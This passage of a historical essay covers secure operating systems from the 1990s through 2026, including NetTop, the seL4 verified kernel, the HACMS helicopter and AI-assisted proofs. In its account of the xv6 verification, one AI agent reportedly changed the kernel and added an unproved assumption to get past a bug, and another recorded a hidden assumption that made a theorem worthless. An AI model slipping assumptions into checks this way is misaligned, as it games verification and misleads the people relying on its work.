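NT 4.0 finally received a C2 rating that included networked use in December 1999. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) described C2 as widely acknowledged to be the highest rating a general-purpose operating system could achieve, although Multics and Trusted Xenix had both achieved the higher B2 rating.

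### Break-ins

The best-documented intrusion of the period was at Rome Laboratory, the successor to the Air Force centre in New York State where Karger and Schell had debugged their attack on Multics. In March and April 1994 two hackers attacked the laboratory more than 150 times, using Trojan horses and "sniffers", programs that collect passwords as they pass over a network. GAO reports that all 33 of the laboratory's subnetworks went offline for several days. The hackers stole research data on air tasking orders, the wartime messages that give pilots their targets, and used the laboratory to attack NASA and defence contractors. The Air Force put the cost at over half a million dollars, not counting the value of the data. Police in Britain caught one hacker, but nobody had identified the other by 1996.

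Attack totals are much less reliable. GAO repeated the Defense Information Systems Agency's estimate that the department had suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995. The department had recorded 559, according to Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks on DOD networks are rising fast* (1997). An IEEE notice said officials acknowledged that the larger number was only a guess, and it described the incidents as "probes". A firmer figure comes from the agency's own testers, who got into 65 percent of the defence systems they attacked.

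In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders got into at least 11 defence systems through a flaw in Sun's Solaris operating system. They reached logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy. Officials feared that Iraq was responsible, but investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a third in Israel who was guiding them (National Security Archive, 2023).

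These cases show how weak ordinary commercial systems were, but they are poor evidence that the government should have bought A1 machines. The systems were unclassified, and almost nobody had proposed A1 for those. An intruder with a stolen password can log in to an A1 computer too. A1 would have added a barrier between unclassified users and secrets, but separate networks seem to have provided that. Katzaman (1998) reported in *DOD on alert against computer intrusions* that Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said nobody had got past the firewall protecting classified systems.

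Hamre could speak only about the intrusions officials knew of. According to the IEEE notice, the department had detected only a small fraction of its own testers' successful break-ins. Separate networks also do little against a cleared insider, such as someone on the Joint Chiefs' network with a floppy disk.

### NetTop

In the summer of 1999 the NSA's senior advisory board warned that commercial technology that could not provide adequate protection now dominated the government's most sensitive systems. Meushaw and Simard recall that the agency had already tried to add security to commercial computers with an encryption card called Fortezza, which failed because of its cost, inconvenience and compatibility problems. The government was also too small a customer to influence successful software companies. The board wanted a way, within a year, to protect secrets while still using commercial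 products.

NSA researchers built NetTop, which ran VMware, a commercial virtual machine monitor for PCs, on the agency's own SELinux. Each virtual machine ran ordinary Windows and connected to a network of one classification. Nobody could run programs directly on the underlying Linux system, and none of the networks could reach it.

The design could also protect encryption. On an ordinary PC, an attacker who takes over Windows can bypass encryption software running inside it. NetTop could put the encryption in a separate virtual machine between Windows and the network, so that all traffic had to pass through it.

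This design was close to the VAX kernel's, except that Linux and VMware, rather than a small kernel built for analysis, kept the virtual machines apart. The researchers had a working demonstration in July 2000, two months early.

Two groups then attacked NetTop. Seven NSA analysts spent ten weeks trying to break out of a virtual machine, and managed to crash one without affecting the others. In 2001 fifteen interns spent twelve weeks attacking NetTop over networks. Some of them expected to find "holes big enough to drive a truck through", but the configuration was so restrictive that they asked for looser rules to get a first foothold, and they found no fatal flaw. Together the two studies took nearly five person-years, compared with the one or two that testers spent on Multics in 1984. The studies are good evidence about the attacks they tried, but Linux and VMware were far too large for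 anyone to analyse completely.

The NSA's own product division showed little interest in NetTop because it offered less assurance than the equipment the division normally endorsed. Managers met on 10 September 2001 and could not decide what to do with it. After the next day's attacks, Central Command in Florida had to run a war alongside many allies. Each group had its own network, and the command was running out of space and power for computers. NetTop could connect one workstation to six networks.

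The users liked it, but the support staff did not. At first there was no round-the-clock help. When one copy of Windows crashed, an experienced operator naturally pressed the reset button, which restarted every virtual machine on the computer.

More than 18 months passed before the NSA formally approved NetTop for classified use, and then only for separating Top Secret from Secret networks. The interns had been reluctant to recommend it for unclassified networks as well. Intelligence agencies required another round of approval. Even an NSA-sponsored product made largely from commercial parts faced the same kind of delays that vendors had complained about in the 1980s.

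NetTop's inventors had hoped that high sales to companies would lower the price for the government. They licensed it to Hewlett-Packard and to Trusted Computer Solutions, a smaller firm that specialised in government security. Both sold it mainly to defence and intelligence customers and earned most of their money from services, so neither had much reason to cut the price. The NSA bought little because it had outsourced its computer support on terms that did not suit NetTop. By 2008 agencies had installed "several thousands", far more than the sales of SCOMP or the Standard Mail Guard but well under one percent of the department's computers.

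Meushaw and Simard did not know whether companies had no use for NetTop or the vendors had marketed it badly. Karger rejected the NSA's description of NetTop as high assurance, because Linux was too complex ever to reach that standard without major rewriting. He also thought that a system offering only isolation made little sense on a desktop, where extra computers were cheap. Users would soon want to move information between windows, which NetTop did not allow.

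He was right about the assurance, and Meushaw and Simard largely concede this. They thought a moderately secure system that people used would protect more secrets than a very secure one that people refused to use. He was only partly right about the desktop, since Central Command was short of space. But NetTop ran on ordinary PCs, with the Windows software that buyers of SCOMP and GEMSOS had to do without, and still found almost no customers outside government. Few companies needed to keep several classifications apart on one desk, however convenient the product.

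## seL4: a later publicly funded kernel with a complete proof

NetTop relied on Linux, a kernel too large to analyse. In the same years, a group in Sydney wrote seL4, a kernel of under 10,000 lines, and proved mathematically that the code did what its specification required. The Australian government funded the group's employer, NICTA, a national research centre for information technology.

seL4 is a good test of whether the earlier kernels simply came too soon. Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics and PSOS, thought that some of them had. Neumann and Watson (2010), in *Capabilities Revisited*, argued that better hardware, software and formal methods now made possible designs that had been "too far ahead of their times". They were explaining why their own new project deserved support from DARPA (ARPA's later name), so they had a reason for optimism. But the argument is plausible. By 2010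 a kernel could run a whole copy of Linux in a virtual machine, proof tools had improved enormously, and hostile software was no longer mainly a military worry.

### From specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel. It manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages between them, and it leaves drivers, file systems and network software to ordinary programs outside. It controls access with capabilities, tokens that name one object and list what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for a piece of memory cannot touch that memory. The kernel has no built-in labels such as Secret. Whoever builds a system on it decides which programs start with which capabilities, and that distribution is the security policy.

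seL4 belongs to the L4 family, which began in the 1990s with a very fast design by the German researcher Jochen Liedtke. *L4 Microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016) explains that the group wrote seL4 from scratch because verifying code not designed for proof seemed infeasible. Even a kernel of about 9,000 lines strained the proof methods of the time.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first complete proof. The team described the kernel at three levels:

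1. An abstract specification states what each kernel operation does, but not how.
2. A detailed specification, which came from a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code, which programmers translated by hand from the prototype, is the actual kernel.

The team then proved that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one does. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the C code cannot crash, overflow a buffer or do anything else that the abstract specification does not allow.

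Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how the group later extended the chain of proofs in both directions. At the top, they proved that the specification enforces access control and prevents information flows that the capabilities do not permit. At the bottom, they proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code. A tool translates both into a common form, and automatic solvers compare them one short stretch at a time. The comparison would therefore fail if the compiler inserted a hidden trap door into the kernel, a threat Karger and Schell had warned about in 1974.

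An A1 rating required only a proof of the design. seL4's proof also covers the code, which addresses Boyer and Moore's complaint that a design proof establishes nothing about the code.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but the other assumptions remain. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group's own website, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof did not cover the assembly or 1,200 lines of start-up code. The secrecy proof also leaves out timing channels, which Digital had worked hard to limit with fuzzy time. Hardware does not always behave as its manual describes, and a proof that assumes the processor is correct cannot rule out attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers published in 2018. These attacks used side effects inside the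 processor to read memory that should have been out of reach.

### Twenty person-years

Trustworthy Systems estimates that seL4 took about 25 person-years from design to finished proof. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the more familiar figures of two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it.

The seL4 group's twenty person-years come to 36,000 hours at 1,800 hours a year, about what the LOCK team spent on assurance for its trusted software. The LOCK team spent most of those hours on proofs about the design, while the seL4 group produced a proof of nearly the whole kernel. The seL4 group had better tools but also far less to prove, since LOCK's trusted software was more than ten times as large.

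Proof had not become faster per line of code. Twenty person-years for 7,500 lines is fewer than two lines per working day, at the bottom of the range that specialists managed in the 1970s. Part of the time went into new tools and research that a second project would not have to repeat. Members of the group later estimated that software with this kind of proof costs $200 to $400 a line. That is affordable for a kernel, at about $3 million, but 100,000 lines of drivers and network code would cost $20 million to $40 million.

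seL4 is fast enough that speed is not a reason to refuse it. Heiser and Elphinstone report that it passes a message between programs in about 0.1 microseconds on a 2013 Intel processor, while microkernels of the early 1990s typically took 100 microseconds.

### The helicopter

In 2012 DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect whole vehicles. Boeing, NICTA and other contractors began with a small quadcopter and moved on to the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The programme also applied its methods to ground vehicles, including self-driving army trucks.

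The helicopter's mission computer communicated with the ground station, ran the camera and passed commands to the flight computer. The engineers moved its software to seL4 in steps, each of which left the helicopter able to fly. They first put the existing Linux system, unchanged, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Then they gave the less trustworthy software, such as the camera's, its own virtual machine. Finally, they took out the most sensitive functions, such as the encrypted link to the ground, and rebuilt them as small programs running directly on the kernel.

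DARPA also hired professional attackers. At the start of the programme they easily took over the unprotected vehicles. In 2015 they had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and were given control of part of its computer system at the outset, an advantage a real attacker could not count on. They could damage the Linux system they controlled, but they could not break out of it or disturb the aircraft. In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona while under attack from its own camera software and an infected USB stick, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

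A failed attack is limited evidence on its own. The interns who attacked NetTop also failed, and NetTop had no proof. HACMS is more convincing because the proof rules out escapes through kernel bugs, while testers can check only some of the possible ones. The proof did not cover most of the other software on board, which attackers with different rules might have targeted.

The retrofit matters more to the economics than the attack does. Digital had already shown with its VAX kernel that a virtual machine lets customers keep their applications, so seL4 did not have the software shortage that held back SCOMP. But DARPA paid for HACMS, so the project could not show how many customers would pay.

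### Billions of unproved kernels

Kernels without a proof took the large market for small kernels like seL4. Heiser and Elphinstone describe the history of one of them, L4-embedded, a version of L4 that NICTA adapted for small devices. It has about 9,000 lines of code, about as many as seL4. Qualcomm used it in the firmware of its modem chips, and a descendant runs on the security processor in Apple's phones and tablets. Open Kernel Labs, a company spun out of NICTA, announced in January 2012 that its software had shipped in more than 1.5 billion devices.

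These buyers wanted a small, fast kernel that contained faults, and they got one without a proof. Honeywell's marketing staff had expected much the same of SCOMP's customers.

seL4 itself took another route. General Dynamics bought Open Kernel Labs in 2012, and two years later it and NICTA released seL4 as free, open-source software. In 2020 its developers set up the seL4 Foundation, which collects fees from member companies, under the umbrella of the Linux Foundation.

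In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian science agency that had absorbed NICTA, disbanded the Trustworthy Systems group as it shifted money towards artificial intelligence. The University of New South Wales took in part of the group, and three of its leaders founded Proofcraft, a company that does proof work for hire. The work continued with other funding because the code and proofs were public. When Bull closed the Multics laboratory in 1986, nobody outside could continue its work.

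Much of that money still comes from governments. Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had completed the proof that seL4 keeps information confidential on 64-bit Arm processors, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The proof that the code is correct on those processors dates from 2024, and the proof that programs cannot tamper with each other's data dates from 2025. Phones have used 64-bit Arm chips since 2013. In June 2026 Proofcraft also finished verifying the version of the kernel with better support for real-time work, but only for RISC-V processors. Customers therefore often have to choose between the processor and features they want and the version that has the proof. Earlier evaluated products also lagged behind the market, but anyone can now see exactly what the proof covers.

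seL4 has limited commercial use. Its most prominent commercial user is NIO, a Chinese electric car maker, which has based part of its vehicle operating system on the kernel. Ghost, an American self-driving start-up and one of the seL4 Foundation's first members, shut down in 2024. Most other users are in defence or are small firms that build secure devices for governments and infrastructure operators.

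seL4 is only a kernel, so a company that adopts it must also find drivers for its hardware, a file system, network software, and engineers who can divide a product into isolated parts. The usual shortcut is to run Linux in a virtual machine and use its drivers, which confines the unverified code but does not make it more reliable. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, proposed to cut the cost of these missing parts by generating code and proof together. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders support proof tools that fit into programmers' ordinary work and concrete plans to get verified code adopted, the same things that buyers of GEMSOS lacked.

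### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

Every project so far had to limit how much it proved because few people could write proofs, but this has changed very quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported the surprising result that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps, though it still needed an expert as "project manager". Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to transform the economics of verification because, although a language model may invent nonsense, a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model must try again.

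Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries that Anthropic and its partner Theorem published in October 2026. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

It avoided the slowest human task, writing specifications, by reusing tests. Many libraries already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed random data to the library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

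1. Software compiles the library and its harness into a single program for a RISC-V processor. It adds checks that turn an illegal memory access into a crash, so that no such error can pass silently.
2. It then generates a theorem stating that this program never crashes, whatever data comes in.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a proof checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it.
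4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

The project covered 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger.

Each proof holds for every input under 64 megabytes, which no amount of random testing could establish. It assumes that the theorem covers the properties that matter, that the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux are accurate, and that Rocq and the computer it runs on work correctly. The proof applies to a single-threaded RISC-V program with the extra checks compiled in, while users mostly run other builds of these libraries on Intel or Arm processors. Eight days later, Leip (2026) reported an end-to-end proof about a Linux program for Intel-type processors in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, so that gap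 may not last long.

The more serious limit is the harness. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with an invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, so a proof shows only that one read is safe. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream still runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the size of the whole stream, not what remains. For 29 of the libraries, the harnesses called only 22.1 percent of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls, and their versions reach 89.3 percent. Nobody had yet completed proofs with these harnesses, which is harder because a proof must cover every state the library could have reached after any earlier calls.

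These proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof, which compares the kernel with a full description of its behaviour. But they have an economic advantage over every system since SCOMP. They cover software people already use, so nobody has to buy or switch to anything.

### A kernel in 102 days

A closer comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel from MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, using teams of Claude agents to write the proofs. Their theorem covers the compiled kernel and several programs that run on it. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed error messages, whatever the eight processor cores are doing and whenever the power fails.

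| | LOCK | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the main proof | about 1991 | 2009 | 2026 |
| Trusted code | 115,887 lines | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them within the proof | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Labour on assurance | 37,581 hours | about 36,000 hours | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |
| What the proof reaches | the design | the C code, and later the machine code | the machine code |
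| Secrecy between programs | in the design | in the code, except for timing channels | no proof |

Even if both researchers worked on every one of the 102 days, they spent less than one person-year, against twenty for seL4. That figure excludes the cost of running the agents, and it depends on two people with long experience of verified systems, who also used methods that did not exist in 2009. (Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's account of the library proofs.) Still, nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify, and its proof includes the start-up code and assembly that the seL4 proof left out. The saving is too large to be explained by how the effort was counted.

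The last row of the table shows a serious omission for buyers like the Air Force. The xv6 proof shows that a program cannot corrupt the kernel, but it does not rule out one program leaking data to another. The Air Force wanted protection against such leaks in 1970, and seL4 has a proof that covers them.

Maintaining the proof has probably changed more than producing the first one. Any change to the source alters the whole compiled kernel and breaks proofs throughout, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent repaired them within several hours each time. For a kernel of this size, Neumann's old objection that commercial products change too fast for complete proof no longer holds.

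Proof tools are also getting cheaper to run. *RAIN* (2026) reports that an agent built for proofs succeeded on over 90 percent of its tasks at a much lower cost than general programming agents. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) found that a model small enough to run on local machines could prove 341 of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project. An office with classified code could use such a model without sending the code to anyone. Researchers are also working to replace the assumption that the hardware is correct with proof. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof for a modern style of processor design, though a proof about a design does not show that a factory built the chip correctly.

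People still have to decide what to prove, and check that they have proved it. The agents on xv6 were poor at inventing the right abstractions, and some spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal. One changed the kernel and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not noticed. Late in the project the researchers found that a theorem about surviving power failures was worthless, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. Rocq could not have caught this, because the proof was correct. An agent had recorded the assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

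Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proof to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence supports them. Bugs also survive in whatever the proof leaves out. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a data-compression program and proved it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that testers then ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code, but found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered.

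Cheaper proof would have had a limited effect on the cost of the 1980s projects, because even on LOCK most of the money went into building the system, not into assurance. It would have helped more with delay, as products became outdated while their makers waited for proofs and evaluations. But although seL4's proof has been free to anyone since 2014, most makers of phones, cars and servers still use kernels without one.

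## Which explanations fit the cases

The claim that high assurance failed can mean three things. A product fails commercially when its sales do not cover its maker's costs. It fails technically when the engineers cannot finish it or the finished system does not enforce its rules. A security programme can also fail because secrets leak.

Technical failure explains why most of the research prototypes failed. Nobody finished the proofs of PSOS or the UCLA kernel, and KSOS and KVM/370 never earned a high rating. But SCOMP, GEMSOS and Blacker all passed A1 evaluations, and the VAX kernel was good enough for its developers to use for their daily work. LOCK falls in between, because its team proved the design but the system was still too unreliable for serious use. Even the working systems did not satisfy everyone. Cryptosmith writes that multilevel systems rarely gave military and intelligence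 agencies, their most demanding customers, the degree of security they wanted.

Little public evidence exists about leaks. No published account describes a hostile program getting secrets out through an A1 kernel, but few such kernels existed, and a victim would have had good reason to keep quiet. The well-documented break-ins of the 1990s hit unclassified commercial systems, while offices kept classified work on separate networks. Poor sales of secure computers therefore do not show that secrets leaked because offices lacked them. The commercial failure is much better documented, and it has at least seven proposed explanations.

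### Too few buyers

A shortage of buyers could explain the failure of almost every product sold on the open market. A vendor needs many sales to recover the cost of a proof, but only governments classify data by level, and by the 1990s even they could use separate computers for each level instead.

Saying that these systems had too few buyers comes close to restating that they failed, since a computer with under 30 sales had too few buyers by definition. A shortage of buyers helps explain the failure only if buyers were scarce for reasons other than the product's own faults.

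Digital would have needed to sell about 2,000 machines to bring its kernel's development effort down to a tenth of a person-year per machine. That is one for every 1,000 computers the Defense Department owned in the mid-1990s. This ratio makes the target look easier than it was, because most of those computers were cheap personal machines and a VAX served many people. Still, the department was probably big enough to support one line of A1 computers if it had bought them as a single customer. Instead, hundreds of offices decided separately, and few wanted such a machine at its price and with its software when they had other ways to keep secrets apart. So the other causes partly explain the small market.

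MacKenzie and Pottinger add that the end of the Cold War and cuts in defence budgets made special systems look expensive. They do not think this was the whole cause, and the dates support that view. Honeywell had given up Multics by mid-1986, SCOMP was selling badly in the 1980s, and Digital dropped its kernel in 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Delay, price and missing software

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building a demonstrably secure system and getting it evaluated took years, so the product was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers chose newer, cheaper and less secure products. Low sales then raised the cost of each unit, which put off more buyers.

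Delay explains the failures of the VAX kernel and LOCK well, since both were time-sharing systems that matured when offices were moving to workstations. Multics also became outdated, but mainly because of its hardware, not its security work. Blacker took about seven years and still went into service because its buyer had no rival product to choose. Delay therefore did the most harm where customers had alternatives.

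The effect of price is harder to isolate. The best test is Trusted Xenix, which sold poorly even after IBM had absorbed most of its cost, but its age makes the comparison unreliable.

Missing software hurt SCOMP and GEMSOS because buyers could not simply run their existing programs on them. The VAX kernel ran VMS, and LOCK and Trusted Xenix ran Unix programs. None of these three found a large market, so running customers' software, though necessary, was not enough. However, the VAX kernel and LOCK also lacked features that offices had come to expect, such as Ethernet support or graphics.

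### Government as grader, exporter and customer

The complaint about evaluation is strongest when it concerns uncertainty rather than length. A company can budget for a known expense, even a large one, but not easily for a process whose rules may change partway through. Secure Computing kept LOCK out of evaluation for this reason, and IBM grew tired of the process with Xenix. Schaefer, the evaluation centre's former chief scientist, concluded that its slow and overcautious process eventually ended vendors' participation, largely because they could not predict the cost or the time.

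That is a serious admission, but vendors completed 60 evaluations at C2 and B1 under the same centre. They put up with the process when they expected to sell the product anyway. seL4 never had to pass through the centre, and anyone can check its proofs, but it has not found a mass market either.

Export controls explain much less. They gave Digital one more reason to cancel the VAX kernel, but they do not account for the poor sales of SCOMP or Trusted Xenix.

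The government's own inconsistency was more damaging. One part of the government invited firms to build secure systems, but Honeywell's staff remembered other offices relaxing their requirements when it was time to buy. Schaefer adds that parts of the government never accepted the need for such systems. When his centre was trying to make the Orange Book a Defense Department standard, more than one agency wanted it to be optional, arguing that there was "no validated computer security threat".

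Blacker shows that a government customer could keep to a strict requirement. Nobody knows whether the government could have created an open market by enforcing A1, because it never tried. "C2 by '92" is the closest it came, but C2 mostly required features that ordinary customers could also use. A1 would have required vendors to do much more work that ordinary customers did not want.

### Rules that got in the way

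The remaining explanation is that customers did not want this kind of security, even in a cheap and up-to-date product. Early evidence comes from ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for ARPA in the late 1960s, before the Bell-LaPadula model. ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and limited access to people who had permission for every one of those files. Schaefer, who travelled to the Pentagon to help its users, recalls that the list of permitted readers soon shrank to one person, so users would close a file and find that nobody else could open it.

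The Military Message Experiment tested a later design. From 1977 to 1979, the operations staff at Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii handled messages on SIGMA, a system written by the University of Southern California. SIGMA ran on an ordinary, insecure operating system but behaved towards its users as if it ran on a security kernel. Each terminal screen had several windows, which could have different classifications, and lights showed the classification of the current window.

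An early design for such a system applied the no-write-down rule strictly. An officer could not use the automatic reply command to send an Unclassified answer to a Secret message, because the command copied the addresses and subject line from the original. The staff rejected this restriction, so the designers added a trusted process that could move information to a lower classification, but the user had to press a key to confirm each transfer.

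Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff (1982), in *Military Message Experiment*, judged the result "tolerable" and said the restrictions did not make the system less useful. Lipner cites the same experiment as proof that a system based on the model was almost unusable for email at several classifications. The two judgements are consistent if Lipner meant the strict rules, since Wilson and colleagues were describing the relaxed ones.

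The relaxed version was less secure than it looked. Interviews at the end showed that few users understood what the lights and confirmation keys were for, and many found the keys an unnecessary bother. Users who press a key without knowing why offer little protection against a Trojan horse. Wilson and colleagues argued that confirmations would still limit how much a malicious program could release. They also partly excused the users, noting that the staff who received the original training had moved to other posts, and that the users all worked in a Top Secret area and trusted computers completely.

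The experiment provides little evidence about sales, since nobody had to choose the system or pay for it. The system was also very slow at first (five users could overload it in January 1978), for reasons unrelated to its security rules. The experiment's best evidence is that people could work with the rules once someone had made exceptions, but the exceptions reintroduced some of the danger the rules were meant to prevent.

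### System Z and the banks

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory attacked the model's mathematics in 1985. According to an abstract reprinted by Softpanorama, he was answering people who thought the model better than its rivals partly because Bell and LaPadula had proved the Basic Security Theorem. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe his counterexample, System Z, which works like this:

1. The system starts in a secure state, with every user, program and file correctly labeled.
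2. Someone makes a request, of any kind.
3. The system lowers every label to the lowest level and grants the request.

Every file is now Unclassified, so nobody can read up or write down. McLean argued that each state obeys the rules, so the theorem holds, yet an uncleared user can read everything. The rules compare labels at a given moment but do not specify who may change the labels.

In *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, Bell (1988) held that a security model is like a model in science or engineering, an abstraction that helps people study a particular problem. He accused a recent critic of errors of reasoning and of confusing this kind of model with a model in logic, which is an interpretation of a formal theory. His abstract doesn't name the critic, who was probably McLean.

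Bell argued that a designer who lets anyone relabel secrets has modelled the wrong problem, and that no theorem can prevent this. Defenders can also exclude System Z by forbidding label changes while the system is running. McLean still had a good point, because the theorem proves less than its admirers had claimed and doesn't supply the rule about changing labels.

System Z probably didn't lose any vendor a sale. No product worked the way it did, and none of the people who explained the poor sales of SCOMP or the VAX kernel mentioned it. It affected researchers, some of whom moved to noninterference, the stricter condition that LOCK used. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that critics found noninterference even more rigid and thought it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

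Banks, which feared tampering more than leaks, had a more practical objection. A bank wants a clerk to change a balance only through a program that debits one account and credits another, and it may want a second person to approve a large payment, but secrecy labels can't express either rule.

Commercial customers did not adopt mandatory controls, even though the controls could protect integrity instead of secrecy. Biba's integrity rules dated from the 1970s, and Digital built them into its kernel. Lipner published a paper in 1982 on using mandatory controls in commercial applications. Type enforcement suited banks better, because it can force data through a fixed sequence of programs, but it arrived after the Orange Book had made labels the standard.

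### The causes compared

In the table below, "yes" means that a participant or a well-documented event links the cause to the product's fate. "Partly" means that the cause was present but its effect is unclear, and a dash means there is no good evidence either way.

| Case | Few willing buyers | Late or outdated | Missing software or features | Evaluation | Export controls | Requirements waived | Unwanted rules |
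|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multics | partly | yes | no | partly | – | partly | partly |
| SCOMP | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | yes | – |
| GEMSOS | yes | – | yes | partly | – | – | – |
| Blacker | no | partly | no | partly | – | no | no |
| Autodin II | no | yes | – | partly | no | no | – |
| VAX kernel | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | – | – |
| LOCK | yes | yes | yes | partly | – | – | – |
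| Trusted Xenix | yes | partly | no | yes | no | – | – |
| seL4 | yes | partly | yes | no | no | – | no |

Few willing buyers, lateness and missing features recur in most of the cases. The VAX kernel is the only case where export controls clearly mattered. SCOMP is the only one with direct testimony that requirements were waived, though Schaefer's stories suggest waivers were common. Some causes outside the table also affected only one system each, such as the VAX kernel's dependence on special microcode and the court fight over the meaning of "formal specification" in Autodin II's contract.

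Several causes cannot be separated on this evidence. When an office waived its A1 requirement, the vendor saw only that it had one buyer fewer. Price, delay and low sales each made the others worse, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It is also hard to tell whether offices were avoiding unwanted rules or choosing cheaper hardware, since those that found labels tiresome and those that found separate computers cheaper both bought separate computers.

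Buyers often took a security feature but declined the evidence that it worked. Honeywell's marketing staff expected A1 to add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system. Secure Computing sold type enforcement in its firewall without the proofs, and manufacturers put an unproved relative of seL4 into more than a billion devices. A shortage of applications or a dislike of labels cannot explain this.

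### Security that buyers cannot see

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge (not the James Anderson of the 1972 panel), offered an economic explanation of why buyers pay too little for security. Part of it comes from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. If buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, they will pay only an average price for either. Owners of sound cars then withdraw them, and the average quality falls. Software buyers are in a similar position, because a secure system and an insecure one look the same until someone attacks.

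The early penetration tests fit this account. Schaefer recalls that when the System Development Corporation broke into its clients' computers, some clients refused to believe the results until they watched a break-in. Clients also ordered the company not to reveal unfixed flaws. Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that managers of penetrated systems rarely allowed anyone to publish the details. Other buyers could not learn from those failures, and Schaefer notes that vendors faced no overwhelming demand to fix the flaws.

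The rating scheme, in which expert evaluators inspected a product and gave it a simple grade, helped with this problem less than its founders hoped, partly because ratings lagged behind products and applied to configurations that few people used. But ignorance does not fully explain the commercial failure, since the centre's own managers knew the rated systems better than almost anyone and most of them still avoided using one. Schaefer says that new users found the consequences of the two security rules confusing and frustrating.

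Anderson also argues that people neglect security when someone else bears the loss. His standard example was cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could leave the customer to prove the error. The British banks became careless and suffered more fraud.

This explanation fits government offices well. An office that bought an ordinary computer benefited from its speed and software every day. If a spy copied its files, the harm fell on the country, and the office might never find out. Buying a multilevel computer meant paying for it immediately, and the office's security officer risked prosecution if the machine leaked. The Air Force had faced the same problem with Project Guardian.

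Anderson's argument also explains Blacker. The Defense Department owned the whole network and would suffer from a leak anywhere on it, so it had a reason to pay for strong protection. The department also owned Autodin II but chose encryption instead, which shows that such a buyer will look for a cheaper way to get the protection. But the economic account can be made to fit almost any outcome. It would be more convincing if someone had measured what the offices expected to lose from leaks. The Anderson panel's $100 million was the cost of workarounds.

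### Lipner and Schell

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He argues that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes it asked for. He calls mandatory security and its formal models "blind alleys" that diverted researchers and vendors. But he credits the programme with making vendors more aware of security and starting international cooperation on evaluation.

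Schell thinks the engineering succeeded and the industry ignored it. In their 2002 retrospective, he and Karger said that the kernel approach, speculative in the 1970s, had since proved an effective defence against professional attackers who plant malicious software. They cited the VAX kernel as evidence that a full commercial operating system could run on a kernel designed for A1, and GEMSOS as evidence that such a kernel could work in the field. Blakley and Cranor (2022), in *Episode 3*, a podcast interview with Schell, similarly write that the effort to create a market failed but that no later design principle has achieved comparable security.

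Neither Lipner nor Schell is neutral. Lipner cancelled the VAX kernel and later created Microsoft's process for building security into ordinary commercial software, while Schell went on selling GEMSOS. But they agree on the main facts, that the kernels could be built and that hardly anyone bought them.

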